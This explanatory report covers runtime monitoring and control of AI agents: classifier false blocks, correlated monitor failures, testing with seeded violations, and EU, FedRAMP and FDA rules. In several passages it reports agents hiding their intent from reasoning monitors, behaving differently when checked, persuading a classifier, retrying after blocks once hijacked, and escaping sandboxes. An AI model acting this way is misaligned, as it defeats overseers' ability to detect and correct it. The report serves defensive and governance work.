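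Auto mode has a similar limit on repetition. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

### Remedies and their costs

A company can try out a new rule without enforcing it, as Kaptein and colleagues advise. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that runs such "shadow" policies alongside the active ones and logs where they disagree. It warns that neither disagreements nor block rates are error rates until people have judged the cases. In the example with a million actions, reviewers could label a random sample of 300 of the 5,090 alerts. They would probably find about five real violations, enough to show that most alerts are false. Finding missed violations is much harder, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged actions would probably contain none. During the trial, all 100 violations go through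 unless another rule stops them. The trial also can't show how the agent would have reacted to a block.

Second-stage review reduces false interventions but lets more violations through. If 100 of every 100,000 actions checked by auto mode are dangerous, then at the rates from Anthropic's real traffic, the first stage alone would block about 8,490 harmless actions and miss about 7 dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier would block about 400 harmless actions and miss 17 dangerous ones. If people did the second review instead, the 5,090 alerts in the earlier example would take them about 170 hours at two minutes each.

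Milder interventions make each error less disruptive. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false block usually leads to just one retry. If errors were independent, the chance of three false blocks in a row during a 200-step task would be about 1 in 80,000. The real chance is higher because the classifier is likely to make the same mistake about a similar request. Agents also don't always find another way, as AgentGuard's 55 runs with unfinished work show. Allowing retries also gives a hijacked agent more attempts.

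When their monitor flagged a doubtful run, Kumar and colleagues had a stronger model take over the planning instead of stopping the run. This raised the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 84.5%, whereas stopping every flagged run would have lost some that were going to succeed. The handovers required the stronger model's time on 38 of 361 tasks.

An appeal can correct the errors that remain, but it should come from the person affected, not the agent. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier because the agent could otherwise persuade it to allow an action it should block. For data leaks, auto mode is designed never to grant an exception. A user who thinks such a block is wrong has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This makes it harder to release secrets with a hasty click, but also harder to correct a false block.

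## Whether the loop itself can be relied on

A feedback loop that rarely stops harmless work can still let violations through. To stop a violation, the loop has to observe the action, its signals have to measure what the company thinks they measure, it has to classify the action correctly, and its intervention has to take effect. If each of these succeeds for 95% of violations, and the failures are independent, the loop stops about 81% of violations (0.95⁴). The loop also has to fail safely, because it will eventually break down.

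### How control fails

Safety engineers look for such failures with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA is part of STAMP, an approach that treats an accident as a loss of control, meaning that a system leaves the limits its controller should have enforced. This can happen even when every component works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to systems that contain AI.

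In STPA, an analyst starts from the harm to avoid, maps who controls what, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. The method covers four ways this can happen, shown here with the support agent.

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The engine lets a €500 refund through without a manager's approval |
| Given when not needed | The engine blocks a refund that the manager has approved |
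| Given at the wrong time | The engine cancels a payment after the bank has sent it |
| Given for the wrong duration | The agent gets its refund permission back while a planted instruction is still in its memory |

The analyst then looks for causes in the sensors, the controller, the actuators (the means by which the controller acts) and the delays between them. Barrett and colleagues work through the example of an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agent flags bomb threats in chat groups. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with threats they learn about from other sources.

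The sensors fail if the sampled chats don't represent the rest. Chin and colleagues add that a sensor can be too coarse. For instance, a log of daily refund totals can't show that one customer received twelve refunds.

The controller can fail because its rules are bad or because its picture of the system is out of date. The agency's staff might miscalculate the agent's error rate and make the wrong correction, or they might keep searching for old code words after the plotters have adopted new ones. Barrett and colleagues also describe controllers who know about a fault but keep the system running because their organisation depends on it.

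An actuator fails when a correct decision has no effect. Suppose the company withdraws the support agent's access to the customer database, but the digital pass the agent already holds stays valid for an hour. The control plane shows the access as withdrawn while the agent keeps reading records.

Timing failures can affect the outer loop too. The agency needs time to approve, test and install new search terms, and until then its agent misses threats that use the new code words.

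Barrett and colleagues studied people controlling a single system and left out automated controllers and groups of agents. A company that uses their method would have to analyse the policy engine twice, once as the agent's controller and once as something the company's staff control. Barrett and colleagues also didn't compare STPA with other methods, and they warn that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard.

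### Why two failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose an agent handles 1% of cases wrongly and its monitor also misjudges 1%. If these failures are independent, both fail on 1 case in 10,000. If they fail on the same cases, that rises to 100 in 10,000, and the monitor prevents none of the agent's errors.

Real systems usually fall in between, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and neither component ever fails on them. On the other 10%, each fails one time in ten, independently of the other. Each still has an overall failure rate of 1%, but both fail together on 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of cases. That is ten times the 0.01% found by multiplying the two overall rates.

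Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two ordinary components, A and B:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the overall failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each component fails on a particular input. The covariance measures how much these chances rise and fall together. In the example it is 0.09 percentage points, nine times the product. Engineers rarely know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

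A company can avoid the problem by testing the monitor on the agent's own errors. In the example, the monitor misses 10% of them, so the correct rate of uncaught errors is 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. The monitor is still useful because it catches nine errors out of ten, but a company relying on its overall failure rate of 1% would have expected it to catch ninety-nine out of a hundred.

### A monitor that may be perfect

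Littlewood and Rushby also found a case in which multiplication is valid. It arose from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The secondary system is simple and hard-wired, so an assessor might believe, without being certain, that it has no design faults.

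For such a pair, the chance that both fail when the reactor needs to shut down is at most

p_A × p_B

where p_A is the chance that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B is now the chance that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that it has any fault that could ever make it fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect.
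2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.
3. Whether the simple system is imperfect is a fixed fact about it, so it tells us nothing about whether the complex system will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

If both are 1%, the bound is 0.01%. Two independent 1% failure rates would give the same number, but it means something different here. Of 100 companies with such a monitor, 99 would have one that never misses a violation and the last might have one that misses every violation, but no company would know which kind it had.

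For the claim of perfection to be credible, the monitor must be very simple or thoroughly verified, preferably both. A single known miss disproves the claim. A language model that judges other models has known misses, so its p_B is 1, and the bound is no better than the agent's own failure rate. A short program that blocks refunds above a limit could credibly be called perfect.

Even a perfect monitor is reliable only for the property it checks. The data check that blanked the pilots' screens on the American Airlines flight in 1997 worked as specified, but the specification was wrong.

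Causes that affect both systems need a separate term. If C is the probability of such a shared fault, the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

Littlewood and Rushby suggest values of 10⁻⁵ for C, the contribution from shared faults, 10⁻³ for the probability that the complex system fails, and 10⁻² for the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Adding C to the product of the other two gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from shared faults. For a monitor that watches a system continuously, they add a similar term for shared parts such as sensors.

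In Raj's example, the index would be a shared part if both the support agent and the policy engine read it. Suppose outdated documents in the index cause violations in 0.2% of tasks, the agent breaks rules for other reasons in 1%, and the engine has a 0.1% chance of being imperfect. The bound is 0.2% + 1% × 0.1%, or 0.201%. Even a perfect engine would lower it only to 0.2%, so a separate register of current policies would help far more than a better engine.

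Reducing false alarms can create such a dependence. When an Airbus A340 ran short of fuel over Europe in 2005, a separate device was monitoring the fuel level. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored this device unless both fuel-control computers had failed, and one of them still appeared healthy. The warning therefore depended on the computers it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably set it up this way to avoid false warnings.

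*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) extends the analysis to include the assessor's uncertainty about the numbers. Littlewood and Rushby summarise its rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, she can be 85% confident that the joint failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

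### Correlated errors between language models

Companies often use one language model to check another, hoping that different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with existing answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

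Models from the same company were more likely to agree when both were wrong, but so were more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. Buying the monitor from another supplier may therefore help less than a company expects, especially if both models are accurate. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. A monitor could approve an agent's errors for the same reason.

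Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The figures also cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by taking all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculating the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each get 20 questions wrong, 10 of them in common, and give the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 60%, while this one gives 6 out of 30, or 20%.

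More recent results also show that models' errors are strongly correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. Weaker models in the group may explain some of the gap between the vote and the best model.

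*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, but the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

These studies tested exam answers and forecasts, not monitors watching agents. They are good evidence against assuming independence, but a company can't use them to calculate its own monitor's miss rate.

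Models with correlated errors may still disagree often. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models disagreed highly when they monitored written reasoning, with GPT-4o-mini the most oversensitive and GPT-5-Nano the least sensitive. Even two versions of the same small model differed in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), where the version that reasoned before answering had a clearly lower miss rate. But if a strict monitor already flags everything a lenient one does, the lenient one adds no protection, however often they disagree. A different kind of check, such as comparing a refund with the bank's record of the original payment, is more likely to catch what a language model misses.

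### When a signal becomes a training target

A signal is useful because it tends to accompany the behaviour the company cares about. Training on the signal can break that connection by rewarding whatever improves the signal, whether or not the behaviour improves. This is often called Goodhart's law.

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 actions break a rule, and the monitor flags 90 of them. The developer then trains the agent until it triggers no more alerts. At best, the 90 flagged violations disappear and the 10 unflagged ones remain. The agent is safer, but the monitor catches none of its remaining violations. If training instead changes 30 of the 90 into forms the monitor doesn't recognise, 40 violations remain. The dashboard shows zero alerts in both cases, so the company can't tell which has happened.

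*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Baker and others in which an agent trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide its intent. Such training would be especially harmful for a company that relies on monitoring written reasoning, which was already a weaker signal for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor.

The outer loop can have the same effect without any training. If a team tries twenty versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the fewest alerts, it may have chosen the version whose violations are hardest to detect. A manager whose bonus depends on reducing alerts has an incentive to raise the alert threshold.

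Capable models may also adapt to monitoring even when nobody has trained them against it, for instance by behaving differently when they expect a check. A company should therefore keep at least one measurement, such as a random audit that the agent can't predict, out of both training and the choice between versions. If alerts fall but the audit finds as many violations as before, the alerts are no longer a reliable measure of violations.

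### When the loop is unavailable

If the policy engine doesn't respond, the agent can continue without a check (the loop fails open) or wait until the engine is back (it fails closed). Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day and the engine is down 0.1% of the time, about nine hours a year. The agents would attempt about 3,650 tasks in those hours. With the earlier costs of €99 for a missed violation and €1 for a needless stop, the choice depends on how many of these tasks would break a rule.

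| Tasks that would break a rule | Yearly cost of failing open | Yearly cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about €720 | about €3,640 |
| 2% | about €7,230 | about €3,580 |

The break-even point is 1%, the same as the threshold for a single action. The company should use the violation rate it expects during an outage, which may be far above normal. An attacker might disable the engine before misusing an agent, or a runaway agent might overload it.

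A system that fails closed needs a fallback too, because a monitor only turns a malfunction into a loss of function, as Littlewood and Rushby write. An agent that drafts advertisements can wait an hour for the engine to recover, but one that assigns ambulances needs dispatchers ready to replace it.

A company can also choose separately for each kind of action. While the engine is down, the support agent could keep answering questions about opening hours but issue no refunds.

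Neither setting helps if the engine fails silently. For example, a faulty update could make it return a violation score of 0 for every action. The agent would still receive each answer on time and continue. To detect this, the company could send the engine a forbidden test action every ten minutes. If the engine didn't block it, the software would treat the engine as unavailable and apply the chosen setting. Such a total failure would then last about ten minutes at most.

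### Many rules and slow drift

Rules that are sound individually may not work together in a loop. One rule might require the agent to email every customer about a decision within 24 hours, and another might forbid external email after the agent has read restricted data. An agent that needs restricted data to decide a case can't obey both. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, so staff can't examine every pair by hand.

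One intervention can also trigger another. If one rule blocks a refund and the agent tries four other ways to issue it, the extra steps may trigger the rule against runaway tasks. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a new keyword that makes the agency's agent flag far too many chats or become less accurate overall.

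The company should therefore test the whole set of rules after each change, not just the new rule. It can replay recorded runs to find conflicts and unexpected blocks, and do some live runs in a sandbox to see how the agent reacts to them.

Slow drift is hard to detect because no single observation looks alarming. Suppose the share of refunds issued without a receipt starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. An alarm that goes off when the share rises more than 0.5 points from one week to the next will never sound, even though the share reaches 7.2% after a year. An alarm with the same limit that compares each week with the original 2% would go off in week six. But it would also go off after a legitimate policy change that raised the share past the limit, so somebody has to approve each new baseline.

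Drift within a single run poses a similar problem. Thirty steps that each score 0.02 would all pass a threshold of 0.05, but together they carry a 45% chance of a violation if the risks are independent. That figure is far too high if the scores all reflect the same doubt, as can also happen when many policies score one action. The loop therefore has to assess the steps together.

Language models are not yet reliable as monitors that predict harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested them in this role and found that they did worse when the individual steps looked more innocent. Some judged each step in isolation and missed the pattern, while others trusted a run because it followed formal-looking procedures.

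The people who run the loop can also become complacent. Barrett and colleagues, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describe how this happens in organisations when nothing goes wrong. Staff skip a check, an old rule stays in force after the system has changed, and the weaknesses accumulate until an event exposes several of them at once.

### Testing the loop

A company can test its loop by seeding violations, which means deliberately sending it actions that it should stop. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

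(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Seeded violations | Misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A perfect result in 300 tests supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 1%, and only if the tests are independent. Rewording one planted instruction 300 times may provide little more evidence than a single test.

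The limit applies only to violations like those seeded. If such violations make up 80% of real ones, and nothing is known about how the loop handles the other 20%, the overall miss rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 20%, or about 21%. Littlewood and Rushby require that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and that there is a reliable way to tell whether each result was right. Under those conditions, they consider testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, which would take about 30,000 tests without a miss. If staff find a miss and change the monitor, they must restart the count, because the earlier tests were of a different monitor.

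Tests with seeded violations should run through the whole loop. If a test ends when the engine returns a high score, it won't show whether the agent's digital pass still works. The company can use dummy accounts to check that the payment stopped and that the fallback left the records in order.

Audits of unflagged actions can find violations that nobody thought to seed. But when violations are rare, a random audit that finds none proves little. If auditors checked 3,000 unflagged actions and found no violations, there could still be about 1,000 missed violations per million unflagged actions. Auditors can find more by checking a larger share of the riskier actions, such as large refunds or actions that scored just below the flagging threshold, but they then have to weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

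A second source of information, such as customer complaints, gives another estimate of the share of violations the loop catches. If complaints reveal 40 violations and the loop had flagged 30 of them, it appears to catch about 75%. This estimate is probably too high if customers and the loop both tend to notice the obvious cases. Two models can have correlated errors in the same way.

A trial period tests the loop under real conditions, but it may pass without a serious violation by luck. If serious violations occur at random, on average once every two months, a three-month trial has a 22% chance of containing none. The company would need a six-month trial to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It should choose the length beforehand, since Barrett and colleagues warn that people may take a period without accidents as proof that a safeguard was unnecessary.

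According to Barrett and colleagues, Leveson considers it a mistake to respond to a missed violation just by blocking that exact action in future, because the same organisational weaknesses will let something else through. If an agent has leaked data with a script, reviewers should also ask why the log recorded the whole script as one step, and who accepted that gap. The company can then seed a range of similar violations and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the tools or the rules. It should also review near misses, such as a wrong payment that an accountant happened to cancel just before the bank sent it.

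## Continuous evaluation in law and public regulation

Several public rules already require companies to evaluate their systems during operation. Most cover the outer loop, where companies must collect records, update risk assessments and report incidents. Few require software that checks each action before it takes effect.

### The EU AI Act

The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as software that assesses people's creditworthiness or ranks job applicants. Most of these duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a bank.

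An amending law, the 2026 Omnibus, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. Guides written before the change still give August 2026 as the start date.

| Article | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | How often to review the risks, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
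| 12 | Automatic logging of events | Which events to log, in most cases |
| 14 | A design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system | How quickly a person must be able to intervene |
| 72 | Collection and analysis of performance data after release | Which measurements to use, and what would count as a decline |
| 73 | Reports of serious incidents to a national authority | How quickly the provider must detect an incident |

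Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to describing an outer loop. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them for normal use and likely misuse, add any risks found in operating data, and take measures against them. It must repeat this regularly, but the Act sets no interval. A provider that reviews its credit software every December could claim to comply even if a recession in February had made the software's estimates useless.

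Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people recognise risks and major changes to the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, the Act specifies minimum contents, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It sets no such minimum for a lending agent. A provider might log every decision but not the documents the agent had read, and an investigator then could not trace a wrong refusal to an outdated policy. Companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. If an applicant challenges a refusal after eight months, the bank may have deleted the record.

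Article 14 of the Act requires that a person be able to override the system's output and halt the system in a safe state, so the design needs something like a fallback. But if an agent can email a customer's file in two seconds, a person may not press the stop button in time to protect the customer, even though the button may comply with the Act.

Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that effective oversight of agents requires a recorded decision to permit each consequential action, deny it, or send it to a person. He promotes an open-source tool that produces such records. His reading is stricter than Article 14 itself, which requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy and doesn't generally mention single actions. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm each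 match before anyone acts on it. Because lawmakers explicitly required a check on single decisions in that case, it is hard to argue that they implicitly required one everywhere else.

In a reply, Remy Wehrung objected that the more basic question is why anyone gave an agent permission to read, export and delete data. Sirkkavaara answered that outsiders can't test a company's justification for those permissions without seeing what the agent did with them. They agreed that companies need to justify permissions before granting them and keep evidence of how agents use them.

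After release, Articles 72 and 73 require the provider to actively collect performance data, some of which may come from deployers, and to report serious incidents. The provider must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within 2 days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A first report may be incomplete. Because the time limit runs from awareness, it does not start for a breach that nobody notices, as with the agent's access to Australia's Medicare portal. A provider that monitors poorly may therefore have less to report than one that monitors well. The reporting duty also covers only serious harm, such as damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights law, so regulators will hear little about near misses.

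The Act can itself be part of an outer loop, since the European Commission can change the list of high-risk uses. However, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add or remove a use. They found the same gap in American and Chinese frameworks. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because no detailed rule can anticipate every case. But it means a provider can't tell which results would bring its product under stricter rules.

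### FedRAMP 20x

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for US government agencies. Under its older method, a provider describes its security measures at length, and an assessor reviews them once a year. FedRAMP 20x replaces much of the description with Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes the provider must keep demonstrating. For example, an indicator might be that every staff account requires a second login step.

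FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, which set out the pilot version, required software to check the technical indicators at least every seven days or, under a stricter requirement, every three. Providers had to check everything else, such as whether staff follow procedures, every three months. They had to treat both a failed check and a failure of the checking process itself as vulnerabilities. A three-day cycle finds a new fault after a day and a half on average, compared with six months for a yearly review. That is much better for catching a badly configured server, but far too slow to stop an agent's email before it is sent.

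FedRAMP assessors have to test whether the provider's checking process works and whether it covers the whole service. They can't accept a screenshot as proof that a setting is correct. They also give no overall recommendation, because FedRAMP makes the final decision. Since their review is mainly a test of the checking process, it should expose a check that always reports success.

Part of FedRAMP is still a checklist. A service needs certification before it can carry the FedRAMP label, and FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) keeps periodic outside assessments, which are optional for Class A, the entry level, and required for Class B. Between assessments, providers must update their certification documents automatically when something changes, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*. The new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027.

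Mondaq's *Time For A Change* notes that providers largely choose and justify their own security methods under these rules. This lets a small company avoid measures designed for a large one, but makes services harder to compare. In the first pilot, the quality of submissions ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing", according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. After the second pilot, FedRAMP reported that assessors still didn't know how deep or broad their tests should be.

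The measured results cover approvals, not security. FedRAMP counted 144 approvals in fiscal year 2025, compared with fewer than 350 in about its first ten years. But the pilot had produced only 12 approvals by then, so at least 132 of the 144 came through the older route. FedRAMP (2025) attributes the progress on its backlog to narrowing the final review and moving nearly all its staff to that work.

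FedRAMP also claims that the pilot improved overall security, but its recap gives no figures on breaches or on how quickly providers fixed faults. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports seven Class A certifications and one fully compliant Class C certification, the class closest to the old "moderate" level, by early November 2026. Nearly 100 other products had begun the process. FedRAMP said agencies already used the pilot products widely, but admitted it lacked the data to show this.

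### The defence department's construct

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025. The department criticised its previous framework for relying on "static checklists" and assessments of a single moment. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. Automated monitoring begins at onboarding, when the system goes into service. The first three phases still come before deployment, and systems must still meet a set of critical security controls.

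The construct builds on an earlier idea called continuous authorization. In 2018 the Air Force's software unit Kessel Run obtained approval for its process of developing and testing software, so it no longer needed a new approval for every update. In *Outpaced*, Carroll (2026) concludes that such reforms made updates much faster but did little to speed up the first approval. A company new to the military may spend months just finding an official with the authority to approve its product.

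Carroll searched public and internal government sources for data on approval times and found no baseline for the whole process or for its stages, so nobody can calculate how much time the reforms have saved. She also considers the construct too recent to judge. According to Federal News Network, the department had still not released its update of the older framework in early 2026.

Better measurements are available in principle. Rachel Bondi, a technology officer at the Navy's information warfare command, told Federal News Network that she cares about how fast staff can detect an intruder, how fast they can remove him, and how fast the system returns to normal. A system that satisfies every control on a checklist could still perform badly on all three.

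Continuous authorization can become a checklist too. Kroger (2026), in *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage*, complains that officials treat it as a certificate and expect new teams to meet the standards of experienced ones on the first day. If an update would reduce the known vulnerabilities in a running system from 100 to 90, for example, officials may still reject it as insecure, which leaves the worse version running. A comparison with the current system would favour the update, provided none of the remaining 90 is more dangerous than the existing vulnerabilities.

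Kroger, who runs a software company, also estimates from its work with several organisations that more than 80% of approval time is spent waiting in queues. If that holds for an approval that takes ten months, the work itself takes less than two months, and halving it would save less than one. Continuous evidence would then help little unless there were enough qualified people to read it.

### The FDA's change control plans

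The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a manufacturer makes a significant change to approved medical software. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance.

Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer's change plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that detects bleeding in brain scans might allow retraining for a new type of scanner if the new version still finds at least 95% of bleeds and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy scans. The manufacturer could then release, without another submission, a version that finds 96% of bleeds and wrongly flags 8% of healthy scans, but not one that finds 97% and wrongly flags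 12%.

This is an outer loop with limits that the regulator has approved. Results from hospitals can prompt a new version, but the manufacturer can't change the acceptance criteria or the intended use whenever it likes. The review of the plan and the test of each version are still checklists. If hospitals' patients change so much that their scans no longer resemble the test scans, a new version could meet every criterion but work worse in practice.

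The guidance reports no measured effect on patients, so it doesn't show whether the plans make devices safer. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't require a new assessment.

### Annual audits, embedded evaluators and safety cases

Public proposals for regulating the most capable AI models differ in how often an outsider examines the company. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit would usually find a fault months after it occurred, and only if the fault was still visible. Auditors are better placed to check whether a company follows its own procedures than to catch an agent breaking out of a sandbox.

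Embedded evaluators could notice such an event much sooner. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

What embedded evaluators can achieve depends on their powers. When OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June, an embedded evaluator might have disagreed, but she could have done little without authority to stop the run or at least to warn somebody outside the company. Embedded evaluators also depend on the company for access, which could make them reluctant to criticise it.

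A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, but a legal duty to undergo audits binds even companies that would rather not have them. The two could work together if the evaluators kept their own record of alerts and disputes and the auditors read it each year, so that auditors no longer had to rely entirely on the records the company chose to keep.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is the kind of evidence-based argument that Rushby called an assurance case. Unlike a predeployment checklist, this check would come during development, because agents can cause harm before release, as they did to Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests.

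The requirement would also put the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator would not have to show that the model was dangerous for training to stop. Someone other than the developer has to judge the case, because a developer that approved its own case would only be giving itself permission.

A safety case can also go out of date during a single training run. Kolt and colleagues stress that developers can't reliably predict which abilities a larger model will acquire. If a case assumes that the model can't break out of its sandbox, another month of training may make that assumption false. The case should therefore name test results that would invalidate it, such as success on a particular hacking test, and the developer should run those tests as training proceeds.

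### Algorithmic regulation

Tim O'Reilly, founder of the publisher O'Reilly Media, argued in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* (2013) that governments should regulate much as software companies manage their services. He described four requirements:

1. Regulators understand the outcome they want.
2. They measure in real time whether they are achieving it.
3. Algorithms, meaning sets of rules, make adjustments as new data arrive.
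4. People periodically examine whether the algorithms themselves are correct and work as expected.

O'Reilly thought laws should set lasting goals, rights and limits, while agencies should revise the detailed regulations as programmers revise code. Spam filters already work roughly this way, since their purpose stays the same but their rules change as spammers change their methods. O'Reilly's strongest point is that many agencies enforce a rule for years without measuring whether it achieves anything.

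*Algorithmic Regulation* (2018), by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, classifies algorithmic regulatory systems by whether their standard is fixed or adaptive, whether they react to violations or predict them, and whether they act automatically or advise a person. This gives eight types. A speed camera that automatically issues fines has a fixed standard and reacts to violations. An adaptive, predictive system might instead revise its own criteria for predicting which benefit claimants will commit fraud, and automatically stop their payments.

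Yeung's concerns about legitimacy apply most strongly to that second kind of system. O'Reilly's method begins with an agreed outcome, but people often disagree about outcomes. A benefits agency may want to prevent fraud, pay people quickly and treat groups equally. No measurement can determine how many honest claimants should wait a week for their money to stop one fraudulent payment. If engineers settle this by adjusting a threshold, they make a political decision without public debate.

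A claimant must also be able to contest the decision. If the agency stops her payment because of something it predicts she will do, she has no past act to disprove. If the criteria have changed again before her appeal, the agency may be unable to explain which ones it used. Yeung's critique shows why a system that reaches its measured target may still be unacceptable, though it doesn't rule out adjustable rules.

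#### Predictability and fit

A rule might require banks to have a person review 10% of automated loan refusals. A bank with 1,000 refusals a week can then plan staff for 100 reviews. But if its software starts making many more mistakes, 10% may be far too low. An adjustable rule could raise the share to 30% when reviewers overturn more refusals, and lower it again when they overturn fewer.

The adjustable rule suits conditions better, but the bank must find staff for 200 more reviews a week, perhaps at short notice. The bank may also treat two applicants with identical files differently because one applied on Monday and the other on Wednesday. It also has an incentive to keep the share low. If overturned refusals lead to more reviews, its reviewers may come under pressure to uphold refusals.

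Motorways with variable speed limits offer a workable compromise. The limit falls in fog or heavy traffic, but signs show drivers the current limit, and the authorities can record which limit applied when a camera photographed a car. The loan rule could work the same way. Lawmakers would set a range of, say, 10% to 30%, and the regulator would publish each change within it, along with the reasons and starting date. Any change outside the range would go back to the lawmakers.

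How much predictability matters depends on what the rule decides. A company can make hourly updates to a filter that blocks planted instructions, since nobody needs advance notice of which attacks it will block. A rule that decides who gets a loan should change more slowly. But delay can do harm. Kolt and colleagues compare harm that spreads through connected systems to an epidemic, in which restricting early on poor information can work better than waiting for good information. Emergency powers to tighten a rule until a set date would allow quick action without making the change permanent by default.

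### Who sees the data

When the regulated company runs the feedback loop, it usually chooses the signals, stores the logs and classifies the violations. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider collects the performance data and, for most of the listed high-risk uses, also assesses its own compliance before release. An authority can request documents and logs, but it can't easily ask for the right log if it doesn't know that anything has happened.

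FedRAMP gives outsiders more information. Providers share machine-readable data with the government, and under the pilot rules they had to include the independent assessment unaltered. But outside checks cost money, and governments sometimes drop them for that reason. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of a separate certification scheme for its contractors, citing the burden on small companies. Self-assessments and selected government-led assessments remained in force during the review.

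Suppose a bank's runtime feedback system raises 400 alerts in a year. Staff confirm 40 as violations and report 2 as serious incidents. A regulator who receives only the two reports can't tell whether the bank classified the other 398 alerts correctly. If she reviews 50 of the 400 alerts at random and disagrees with the bank about 10, the bank has probably misjudged about 80 of the 400.

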